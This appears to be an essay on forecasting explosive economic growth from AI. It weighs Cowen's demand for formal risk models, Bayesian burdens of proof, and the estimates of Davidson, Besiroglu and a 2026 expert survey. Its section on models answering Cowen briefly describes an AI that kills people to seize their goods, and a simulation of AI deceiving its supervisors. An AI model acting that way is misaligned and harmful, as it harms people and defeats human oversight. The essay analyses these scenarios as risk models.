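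Cowen repeated the challenge in May on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, saying that nobody had produced a single model of existential risk from AI after about 20 years of serious discussion. Cowen said that people worried about COVID or climate change could point to models and test them against data, whereas people worried about AI wrote long online pieces that piled argument on argument and raised anxiety. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reposts the episode description, which adds that the worriers are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

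In the same passage, Cowen also said that no idea should be dismissed, and he invited people worried about extinction to show their models. So he did not claim that a possibility without a model has no chance of happening. He also did not apply the demand to economic growth, for which economists would have had many models to show. Some readers answered him with Roodman's and Davidson's growth models, but those forecast output, not extinction.

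Cowen is not easily persuaded by growth models either. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected Charles Jones's model, in which a much larger population, including AIs, leads to explosive growth. Cowen called it "far too much a one-factor model" and argued that the quality of institutions and of the best people matters more. As evidence, he pointed out that many fields have become no more innovative even though the world's effective population has grown greatly.

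This exchange shows why models are useful, even though the model failed to convince, because anyone can check the objection against the equations. Jones's model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, so it is compatible with a growing number of researchers and no increase in innovation. But Cowen's objection about the quality of institutions stands, because the equations have no term for it.

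### What a model is good for

A long chain of plausible steps is often weaker than it feels. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes a blog post in which Cowen complains of a "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". If each of nine steps is 90% likely given the ones before, the conclusion has a 39% chance of being true, and if each is 80% likely, the chance falls to 13%. A modeller has to state which steps the conclusion needs and which are alternative routes to it, while an essay often leaves this unclear.

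Mistakes are also easier to find in a model than in a loose verbal claim, which rarely contains anything as definite for a critic to correct. Aghion and colleagues had published a proof, so Trammell could find and repair an error in it. Economists could trace the tenfold gap between two estimates of AI's effect on productivity to particular inputs.

Another reason to ask for a formal model is that nobody can investigate every alarm. In a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane lists past alarms about overpopulation, exhausted resources and social media, and complains that a new danger appears just over the horizon every five years. A formal model takes time to build, so asking for one filters out worries that nobody takes seriously enough to work on. But it also favours worries that are easy to put into equations, whether or not they are the most serious.

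*Where's the foom?* makes the more practical argument that governments, lawyers and insurers could do more with a simple model than with another ten blog posts. One reader replied that a risk assessment needs an established science to draw on, and that no general science of intelligence exists. The post's author answered that the physicists at Los Alamos didn't need a theory of society to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, because they were modelling one core step. This seems the most useful version of the demand, because it requires modelling only the step people disagree about.

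### Uncertainty mistaken for safety

Cowen's blog post argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee AI's, and that we should go ahead. Alexander thinks this commits what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He then tries three ways of making the argument work, and tests the first two on the imaginary case of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

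One argument for setting the possibility aside is that disasters of this kind have a very low base rate. But nobody has a base rate for giant starships, and the base rate for AI depends on the reference class. A forecaster could count about a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone, or about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which would give a rate of nearly 100%. Forecasters of growth face the same difficulty.

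Extinction can be likely even if it is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander next tries arguing that the number of alternatives makes it unlikely, since the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or long dead. Listing a hundred outcomes doesn't give each a probability of 1%, because some are much more likely than others and anyone can lengthen the list by splitting one outcome into several.

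The last attempt is to treat anything unproven as having no chance. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the coronavirus pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did. Cowen doesn't go that far, and calls extinction a "distant possibility" like every other specific future. Alexander objects that this phrase could mean 1% or the 33% that he gives.

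Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander quotes but doesn't answer. He argues that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so long discussion tends to make people too pessimistic. Something similar may happen with growth. A feedback loop can be written as one equation, but Clancy suspects that many bottlenecks are visible only to people who work in the industry. This is a reason to discount a neat story about explosive growth, though it doesn't establish by how much.

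Alexander also argues that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But the result of treating outcomes as equally likely depends on how they are divided. Explosive growth gets 50% if the only outcomes are explosive growth or not, but 25% if they are decline, steady growth, moderate acceleration and explosive growth. Neither side can therefore derive the probability from ignorance alone.

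### Claims nobody could have modelled in time

Another reply to Cowen is a thought experiment in which someone ten million years ago warns that the descendants of chimpanzees may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. No trend supports the warning. The two animals live on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. To explain the threat, the person would have to speculate about weapons that no animal had invented. The warning would have been right, but nobody could have modelled it and tested the model against data.

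The industrial revolution began long before anyone had a formal growth model. A forecaster in 1750 who refused to consider faster growth until such a model existed would have failed to anticipate it.

These examples were chosen with hindsight, and for every unmodelled claim that turned out to be true, there were surely many that were false. But the lack of a model counts against a claim only if true claims are more likely than false ones to be modelled. Suppose a claim starts with a 10% probability, and the chance that somebody would have modelled it by now is 30% if it is true and 10% if it is false. Finding no model then lowers its probability from 10% to about 8%. The probability would become negligible only if somebody would almost certainly have modelled a true claim by now.

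### The models that followed

Rubi Hudson, who writes about AI safety, took up Cowen's challenge with a model that any economist would recognise. Several consumers own goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill the others before trading starts and take what they own. If consumer $i$ owns $e_{ij}$ of good $j$, which has price $p_j$, the AI can spend

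$$\sum_j p_j e_{1j} \quad\text{if it trades, or}\quad \sum_i\sum_j p_j e_{ij} \quad\text{if it kills.}$$

The second sum is larger, so the model always has an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and no other equilibrium is better for the AI.

Hudson admits that this is almost cheating, since the result follows as soon as the AI has the power to kill. The model was meant to make sceptics say which assumption they reject. They might doubt that an AI could kill everyone, that people would give it such goals, or that it would pursue goals in this way. The model can't settle those questions, but it did draw a specific criticism from a reader, who pointed out that the other consumers in it produce nothing. If they produced something, the AI might gain more by keeping them alive and trading with them.

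Another person built a simulation in which AI systems first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly become less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. According to the builder, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. That verdict is fair, and it shows that Cowen wanted a model to be tested against data as well as built.

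Growth models do better on this second requirement, because economists can calibrate them to a century of automation and check them against it. But economists can't check the models at 20% growth until an economy grows that fast.

### Who has to prove what

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to make the burden of proof more precise. People who call a forecast "too wild" are usually relying on a simple view that makes it seem unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what sets the company apart from a huge number of other start-ups. The simple view gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from there to the forecast.

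Under Bayes' rule, the size of the burden is the final odds divided by the starting odds, where a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. This ratio is how many times likelier the evidence must be if the forecast is true than if it is false. The table shows the ratio for some of Karnofsky's figures from 2021. Most of the starting probabilities come from an Open Philanthropy report that based them only on how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in.

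| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's probability | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can automate science by 2036 | 8% | over 10% | 1.3 times |
| The same by 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 7 times |
| The same by 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 times |
| This is the most important century in history | 0.1% | 15 to 30% | 180 to 430 times |

The claim that AI will arrive carries a light burden of proof and the claim about the century a heavy one, although one person made all four claims and many of the same arguments support them. The label "extraordinary" is too vague to show this difference.

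Karnofsky also considers the objection that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries. This objection makes him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 in particular. For later dates, the main reply is that growth accelerated over the longer run and the recent lack of acceleration could be a "blip".

A commenter answered that slowing trends create a "fairly high" burden of proof, citing the fall in growth since the 1960s and slowing progress in computer hardware. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown in growth matters, but thought it showed only that current trends don't point to an explosion.

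The growth slowdown is good evidence against extending the old growth curve, but weaker evidence against a growth explosion caused by AI, because Davidson's theory also implies that growth should have stopped accelerating when births fell. The hardware argument has held up less well. Companies bought far more chips, so the computing power used to train AI kept growing quickly even as better chips became harder to make. Slower progress in chips could still matter once spending can't rise much further.

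In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad sets a much higher bar. He argues that advocates of the hypothesis owe "many excellent reasons" for their growth claims, and that it is right to give the hypothesis low credence until they provide them. In his view, showing that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it isn't enough.

Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. This hypothesis is about intelligence, not output. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An economy growing by 30% a year would take 26 years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad explicitly separates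 the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which are contentious but "merit serious consideration".

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. The demand for extraordinary evidence then follows from Bayes' rule, and Besiroglu could accept it. But Bayes' rule doesn't establish which claims have a low prior, so the argument about growth again depends on which past cases are chosen.

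### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos worried that a bomb might set off a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview quoted by the physics-forum user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that such a reaction was "incredibly impossible". Bethe said this settled the question.

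A 1946 write-up of the calculation compares the energy that would be released by reactions between nitrogen nuclei in very hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The fire can spread only if the air gains more energy than it loses. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they used the most dangerous plausible value, and the losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but heating enough air to those temperatures would have taken much larger bombs than anyone was then considering.

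This is the best example of what Cowen wanted, a formal model that settled a question about catastrophe. But the physicists built the model because they already took the possibility seriously. If they had ignored dangers until someone modelled them, nobody would have done the calculation.

The written version is also less certain than Bethe remembered. It ends by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. Calculations in this field could go wrong, and a commenter on *Where's the foom?* notes that designers of the hydrogen bomb wrongly calculated that one form of lithium would not add to the bomb's power.

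The method would be hard to apply to growth. The physicists could use the most dangerous values and still get a safe answer, but many economic models produce explosive growth when given the most favourable plausible values for AI. Economists also lack laws, like those of energy, that would hold in an economy unlike any they have seen.

### Climate damages left at zero

Climate economists had models but lacked data on the worst outcomes. Their models use evidence from small temperature changes to estimate the output lost with each degree of warming. For much larger changes, the modellers mostly extended the same smooth curve.

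The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this choice matters. In one widely used curve, based on William Nordhaus's work, warming of $T$ degrees Celsius leaves a fraction $1/(1+(T/20.46)^2)$ of output. Weitzman added the term $(T/6.081)^{6.754}$ to the denominator, which is tiny at low levels of warming but becomes enormous as warming increases.

| Warming | Output lost, original curve | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
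|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 10°C | 19% | 97% |

Economists could hardly distinguish these curves using data from mild warming. Weitzman chose the 50% loss at six degrees by judgement, but the 7.9% figure was no better supported. Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that economists had neither theory nor data to justify such curves at high temperatures. He proposed using rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely and how costly a catastrophe would be.

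A modeller who leaves out a kind of damage because nobody can measure it has in effect set it to zero, and zero is rarely the best guess. Nordhaus later raised his damage estimate by 25% to cover the kinds he couldn't measure. That figure was also a judgement, but a more reasonable one than zero.

Growth models have similar gaps. The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for Anthropic leave out the effect of new research on AI itself, which amounts to setting it to zero. Models that predict explosive growth often do the same with political resistance. Readers need to know what a model leaves out before they treat its result as a forecast.

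In the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane calls research on the economic damage from warming "extraordinarily low quality", because nobody can know what will happen in 100 years. He doubts that a large research effort on AI would do better, so he would rather wait and see than act now. Weitzman also thought the climate models were poor, but he saw this as a reason to insure against the worst.

### Preparing without a forecast

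Economists had this argument about AI in July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now, but gave no probabilities. The statement soon had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

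Acemoglu signed, although his published estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reports that Acemoglu has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. Cowen signed too. The statement is about the economy, not extinction, so his signature doesn't contradict the 2023 demand. Both signatures show that people can support preparing for a transformation without making it their central forecast. They don't show agreement on what to do, because the organisers won broad support by keeping the statement short and vague, as Axios notes.

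Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab quotes him as saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The strength of this argument depends on how fast the economy grows. If a government takes five years to pass and apply a law, an economy growing at 2% a year will be about 10% larger by then, while one growing at 30% a year will be almost four times as large.

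Cochrane replied that policymakers can't sensibly steer a technology before they know what it will do. He told the Cato Institute that governments should react to problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft safety, and that vague fears had held back nuclear power for a generation. He wants anyone who proposes regulation to identify a market failure and show how the regulation would fix it.

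This is a strong objection to restricting AI on the basis of a guess, since a wrong guess could forgo large benefits. It is weaker against inexpensive preparations that would help in many futures, such as better data on employment or plans for supporting people who lose their jobs. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* similarly calls for building the ability to respond quickly instead of trying to steer AI. One reader objected that institutions may be unable to catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate. That reader would probably be right if growth reached 30%.

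### The standard each position implies

The participants ask for different kinds of evidence, partly because they are making different decisions. Cowen, Alexander and Thorstad were not writing about economic growth, so the last column shows how their standards would apply to it.

| Position | What it demands | What follows for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | Enough precedent to exclude a very low prior, then a judgement on the arguments | Assess it now |
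| Clancy | Evidence from similar conditions before trusting a model's figures | Expect faster growth, but give an explosion a low probability |
| Cowen | A formal model, tested against data | Models exist, but nobody can yet test them at 20% growth |
| Alexander | A stated probability with reasons, from sceptics too | "Too uncertain to say" is no reason for a low figure |
| Karnofsky | Evidence strong enough to overcome a stated starting point | The burden depends on the reference class |
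| Thorstad | Many excellent reasons for any claim with a low prior | Weaker economic claims deserve a hearing |
| Cochrane | Visible harm and a market failure before regulation | Wait and see |

Cowen's standard is the hardest to apply to growth. If it is taken strictly, nobody could meet it until explosive growth had begun, when a forecast would no longer be much use. But economists can test individual assumptions while growth is still 2%, for example by measuring how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks or how easily firms replace scarce work with plentiful work.

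## Combining history and models into one probability

Suppose a forecaster has studied the growth record and the growth models and wants a single probability of explosive growth. Each piece of evidence should change that probability only to the extent that rival hypotheses predict the evidence differently. For evidence $E$ and two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$, the measure of that difference is

$$\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

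which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the earlier odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the new odds. If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however striking the evidence is.

### What a century of steady growth rules out

Machines took over much human work in the twentieth century while US growth stayed near 2%, and Clancy treats this as evidence against explosive growth. To estimate how strong this evidence is, we can start with three equally likely views of automation. The inputs are illustrative.

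| View | Starting probability | Chance of a century of steady growth | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large automation speeds up growth | 33% | 0.3 | 14% |
| Only near-complete automation does | 33% | 0.95 | 43% |
| Automation never does | 33% | 0.95 | 43% |

Each final figure is the chance in the third column divided by the column's total, 2.2. If any large automation speeds up growth, past automation should have caused an acceleration, so that view loses more than half its probability. The view that only near-complete automation matters gave no reason to expect one, because past automation was always partial.

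How much the century of steady growth lowers a forecast depends on how much work AI takes over. If AI automates a large part of the economy but not nearly all of it, the chance that growth speeds up falls from 33% to 14%. If it automates nearly everything, the chance falls only from 67% to 57%. Besiroglu agrees with Clancy that an explosion would most likely need automation to accelerate or become complete, so the century of steady growth is mostly evidence against an explosion from partial automation at a steady pace, which neither of them expects.

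Steady growth also can't settle whether near-complete automation would speed up growth, because both sides of that dispute expect steady growth for as long as automation stays partial. Growth before 1880 might help settle it, if growth accelerated then because rising output could support more workers. Suppose the long acceleration had a probability of 0.6 if machines that replace workers can speed up growth, and 0.3 if they can't. Even odds between the two views would then become 2 to 1 in favor of the view that they can. A much larger ratio would be hard to defend, since the ancient figures are rough and the acceleration could have had other causes.

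Some evidence affects the forecast for one date but not for another. In 2021, William Nordhaus published seven tests for signs that information technology was leading the US economy towards explosive growth, using figures such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five tests pointed against it. In the other two, the trends were so slow that extending them put explosive growth around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his estimate of the chance of explosive growth before 2040, but barely changed it for 2050 to 2100. He was right to do so, because Nordhaus's data ended around 2014, and an economy heading for explosive growth in 2090 might have shown no sign of it by then.

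### Averaging over models

A forecaster who can't decide between several models can average their forecasts, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one to use. The result also depends on whether AI that can replace most labour arrives in time:

$$P(\text{explosion}) = P(\text{AI})\times(w_1p_1+w_2p_2+w_3p_3)$$

Each $w$ is a model's weight, and each $p$ is the chance of explosive growth under that model once such AI exists. The next table uses illustrative numbers for an explosive model, a bottleneck model and a plain base rate.

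| Model | Weight | Chance of explosive growth | Weight times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines restart the feedback loop | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Remaining human tasks hold output back | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Plain base rate | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 0.37. If the chance of AI that replaces most labour is 0.5, the chance of explosive growth is 18.5%. Moving 0.2 of weight from the explosive model to the bottleneck model lowers that chance to 11.5%. A forecaster can hardly know such weights to within 0.2, so the decimal places in these percentages mean little.

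The explosive model accounts for 16 of the 18.5 percentage points. Raising the base rate from 5% to 33%, the highest figure from the earlier reference classes, would add less than three points. In this example, the choice of precedents therefore matters much less than the argument over bottlenecks. The choice would matter a great deal to someone who trusted neither model, perhaps because of the ignorance story, and gave the base rate a weight of 0.8.

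This calculation extends Ord and colleagues' formula for an argument that may be flawed, falling back on the base rate if both models are wrong. They also suggest estimating how far to trust an argument by multiplying the chances that its theory is adequate, the model applies the theory adequately, and the calculations are correct. For growth models, the calculations are probably the smallest worry. If the three chances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, the result is about 0.4, the weight in the table.

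Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument makes a conclusion safer if it is independent of the first. Growth models share too many assumptions to be independent, so a forecaster shouldn't set the weights by counting how many published models predict explosive growth.

The weights and the chance that AI arrives must also be based on the same definition of AI. AI that can do three quarters of all tasks is more likely to arrive than AI that can do every task, but it leaves far more room for bottlenecks. Someone who uses the easier definition to get a high chance of AI and the harder one to dismiss bottlenecks will overestimate the chance of growth acceleration.

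Korinek and colleagues did not give probabilities for their scenarios, but the same arithmetic could supply them. A survey average is also a mixture, but it weights people instead of models.

### Counting the same history twice

Economists calibrate a growth model to past growth, and then often cite the match as a reason to trust the model. Many climate scientists think this practice, which they call double counting, is always wrong. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that Bayes' rule allows it. The same data can show which parameter values are best and whether the model is better than a rival. But the comparison has to use the model's average fit over all the values that seemed plausible beforehand:

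$$P(E\mid M)=\sum_i P(E\mid M_i)\,P(M_i\mid M)$$

where $M_i$ is the model with one particular set of values.

Suppose a hyperbolic growth model gives the historical record a probability of 0.9 under a tenth of its plausible parameter values and 0.1 under the rest, for an average of 0.18. A rival model gives the record a probability of 0.3 whatever its parameters. After calibration, the hyperbolic model appears to fit three times as well as the rival, but the record is actually stronger evidence for the rival, by 0.3 to 0.18. Averaging over plausible parameter values removes the advantage a flexible model gets from being adjustable to match almost any record.

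Steele and Werndl give a real example from climate science. In 2002, Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared models in which only human activity changes the climate with models that add natural causes. They used the same temperature records both to estimate how much airborne particles cool the Earth and to conclude that the models with natural causes fit better. Steele and Werndl consider this legitimate because Harvey and Kaufmann tried a range of values for both kinds of model. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl again call the general rule against double counting too crude.

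Bayes' rule forbids updating twice on the same evidence. In their earlier paper, Steele and Werndl imagine a detective who suspects a rich guest because of an earring and some hair found at a murder scene. The detective can't then cite the earring and hair as further evidence of guilt. Similarly, suppose the long acceleration in growth is three times as likely under one theory as under its rival. If the two theories start at even odds, updating on the acceleration raises the first theory's probability to 75%. Updating on it again would raise the probability to 90% without any new evidence.

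A forecaster who combines a base rate with a theory can easily count the same evidence twice. They might start at 10% because growth has accelerated twice before, then raise the figure because a theory that explains those two accelerations predicts another. If the theory is credible mainly because it explains them, the forecaster has double-counted the accelerations. The mixture above avoids this problem because it averages the base rate and the theory as alternatives instead of using one to strengthen the other. Forecasters can check for double counting by asking how much they would trust the theory without any growth figures from before 1900.

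### Davidson's calculation

Davidson began with the two conflicting growth trends, giving more weight to recent data for near dates and to the longer series for distant ones. An appendix to the 2021 report uses Davidson's modified version of Roodman's curve to show how much such weights matter. In the past, growth rose by about 40% on average each time gross world product (GWP) doubled. The modified model randomly picks past changes in growth and applies them to future growth, using a discount that makes older changes less likely to be picked. With a discount of 0.9, a past change loses a tenth of its weight for each halving of GWP going back in time.

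| Discount | Weight of 1940 compared with 2000 | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay in the median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 49% | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 23% | 10 years |
| 0.85 | 61% | 38% | 10% | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 4% | 46 years |
| 0.7 | 22% | 5% | 0.1% | 190 years |

Davidson prefers a discount of 0.9, which gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093, and a 15% chance that it never happens. Discounts of 0.8 or lower seem unreasonable to him for such long forecasts because they rely so heavily on the last 50 years.

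But the age of growth data is a poor measure of its relevance. In Davidson's own theory, growth before 1880 is a bad guide to the future while people do the work, and becomes a good guide again if machines take it over. A steady discount for age can't represent that change. The report's final calculation handles it better because it treats futures with and without advanced AI separately.

Before that calculation, Davidson turned to growth theory and then to the objections. Two objections seemed unconvincing: that 30% growth is unprecedented and that some models predict infinite output. Davidson took more seriously the lack of any sign of an explosion in current data, the tasks that may resist automation, and the limits on how fast a human economy can change. The main report concludes only that the probability is above 10%, from a chance of over 30% that the AI arrives in time and a chance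 of over a third that explosive growth follows. The appendix is more specific:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that can do any job a person could do remotely exists by 2080 | 45% |
| Such AI has a strong tendency to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| Explosive growth if the AI arrives (80% × 75%) | 60% |
| Explosive growth if it doesn't | 2% |

The total is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02, or 28%, which Davidson rounds to 30%. The other outcomes are growth above 5% for more than 20 years (about 8%), growth within its recent range of 1.5 to 5% (about 25%), and slower growth (about 40%). These figures refer to GWP per person, and they count growth as explosive only if it lasts more than ten years, a stricter test than the main report uses. Davidson says that on a different day he could have given anything from 15% to 60% instead of 30%.

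To reach 80% for a strong tendency, Davidson started with the weight on theories in which new ideas drive growth. These theories got their weight because they explain both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth. Davidson raised the figure to 90% because many rival theories also predict an explosion, then lowered it to 80% in case all the theories fail once machines can replace workers. The calculation counts history only once, because it doesn't add a separate bonus for past accelerations. But the weight on the idea-driven theories is probably too high, because theorists built some of them to fit both periods.

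The final cut is also small, implying only about an 11% chance that the theories fail together in conditions nobody has observed. If that chance were 50%, the total would fall from 28% to 16%.

The 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck has the least support, and Davidson admits he has done very little research on it. It is also the number Clancy would dispute most. Raising it to between 75% and 88%, and changing nothing else, lowers Davidson's 60% to Clancy's 10 to 20%.

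The 45% for AI arriving in time is a 2021 average of three forecasts. AI has advanced quickly since then, and someone who now put that figure at 90% would get a combined probability of 54%. But faster progress in AI is mostly evidence about when the AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to the economy afterwards, so it isn't a reason to raise the 60% as well.

### Three arguments for, nine against

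In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu instead listed arguments for and against explosive growth and graded how likely each objection was to prevent it. Their arguments in favour are increasing returns once machines can replace labour, a fast-growing stock of AI workers, and a burst of growth from rapid partial automation.

The argument about AI workers is a useful check on the others because it needs no technological progress at all. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that investment goes into ordinary capital and AI workers, and show that growth passes 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is at most

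$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest. Using one estimate of the brain's computing power and the chip prices of 2023, they put the cost at $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as that, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. Chips were halving in price about every two and a half years, which helps, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

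These are the grades for the objections:

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| Unlikely (10 to 33%) | Regulation; scarce inputs such as land and energy; slow automation; AI that doesn't reliably do what people want; statistics that fail to record the growth |
| Very unlikely (1 to 10%) | Research that gets harder than expected; demand for human-made goods; past technologies that left growth unchanged; physical limits |

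For scarce inputs, Erdil and Besiroglu began with a base rate. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and they counted one new bottleneck in that time, the limit on how fast population can grow. A version of Laplace's rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They lowered this estimate because energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold expansion takes 18 years. A base rate from one bottleneck deserves little weight, so it was sensible to rely more on the physical quantities.

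Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that any figure below 20% is unreasonably low. The grades they give to objections don't lead to that conclusion on their own. Suppose each "unlikely" objection has a 20% chance of preventing an explosion and each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance. If the objections are independent, the chance that none of them prevents an explosion is 27%. If they overlap completely, so that the weaker objections hold only when a stronger one does, that chance is 80%.

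They argue that the objections overlap, because very powerful AI could find ways around many obstacles at once, while disappointing AI would run into most of them. That is plausible, but they don't estimate the size of the overlap, and the final figure depends on it.

Two of the nine entries also don't belong in the calculation. One is that the statistics might miss an explosion, which wouldn't stop it from happening. The other is that electricity had only a modest effect on growth. The record of past technologies is a reason to start from a low probability, but it can't prevent a future explosion. If the other seven entries are independent, removing these two raises the chance that no objection succeeds from 27% to 35%.

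Under Laplace's rule, three past technologies that left growth unchanged gave a starting probability of 20% that AI will cause a growth explosion, and ten gave 8%. To raise either one to 50%, the growth models' agreement would have to be 4 or 11 times as likely, respectively, if AI will cause an explosion as if it won't. Erdil and Besiroglu think the models are strong enough evidence. But once a modeller assumes that machines can replace labour, the equations predict an explosion whether or not one will happen, so the likelihood ratio depends on how reliable such models are in new conditions.

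Grading the objections separately also leaves out Clancy's point that small bottlenecks add up. Five obstacles that each reduce growth by a fifth would together cut it from 40% a year to 13%, although any one of them alone would leave it above 30%.

The review is unclear about what its even odds refer to. The introduction gives even odds that automation and explosive growth both happen, while the discussion gives even odds of explosive growth once automation has happened. These probabilities can't both be exactly 50% unless automation is certain, though both can fit the review's definition of "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%). Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, describes the odds of automation and explosive growth both happening as "about even" and later as "slightly better than even". The review also reports Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but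 Davidson's conditional figure is 60%, so the review's assessment is closer to Davidson's than it suggests.

### From 25% to 75%

Besiroglu ended the debate with Clancy by putting the chance of growth acceleration at 25% to 75%, if AI can do most or all human work. Multiplying by Besiroglu's 80% chance that such AI arrives this century gives 20% to 60% overall, close to the range Davidson might have chosen on different days. The wide range honestly reflects how little the evidence settles, but Besiroglu would have to say which values within it are more likely before someone could use it to decide whether to accept a bet at even odds.

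Besiroglu's reasons for the range include base rates from economic history and the predictions of several growth models. These overlap, because Besiroglu also defends the models by pointing out that they explain the history. Besiroglu also cites the lack of devastating counterarguments, but this is evidence only if somebody would probably have found one by now. Epoch AI notes that growth economists had done little work on the question, so the lack of such counterarguments was weak evidence in 2023.

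In odds, Besiroglu's opening figure of 65% is about 1.9 to 1, while 15%, the middle of Clancy's range, is about 0.18 to 1, so they differ by a factor of about ten. Two smaller disagreements, each by a factor of about three, are enough to produce that gap. One could be about how strongly a century of steady growth counts against an explosion, and the other about how far to trust growth models at 20% growth.

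## What experts forecast, what they bet, and what would change their minds

Clancy and Besiroglu are only two people, and both had studied explosive growth closely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a much wider range of people: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

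### Five groups and three scenarios

Respondents first forecast the US economy all things considered. They then made conditional forecasts for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
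- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it, so a respondent could expect very capable AI that few firms adopt. An ability counts only if AI matches a person on cost and reliability. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%.

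These are the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
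| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

Most official and private growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are around 2%, so 2.5% is slightly optimistic. Some individual experts forecast growth well above 10%, but no group's median forecast is close to 30%, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

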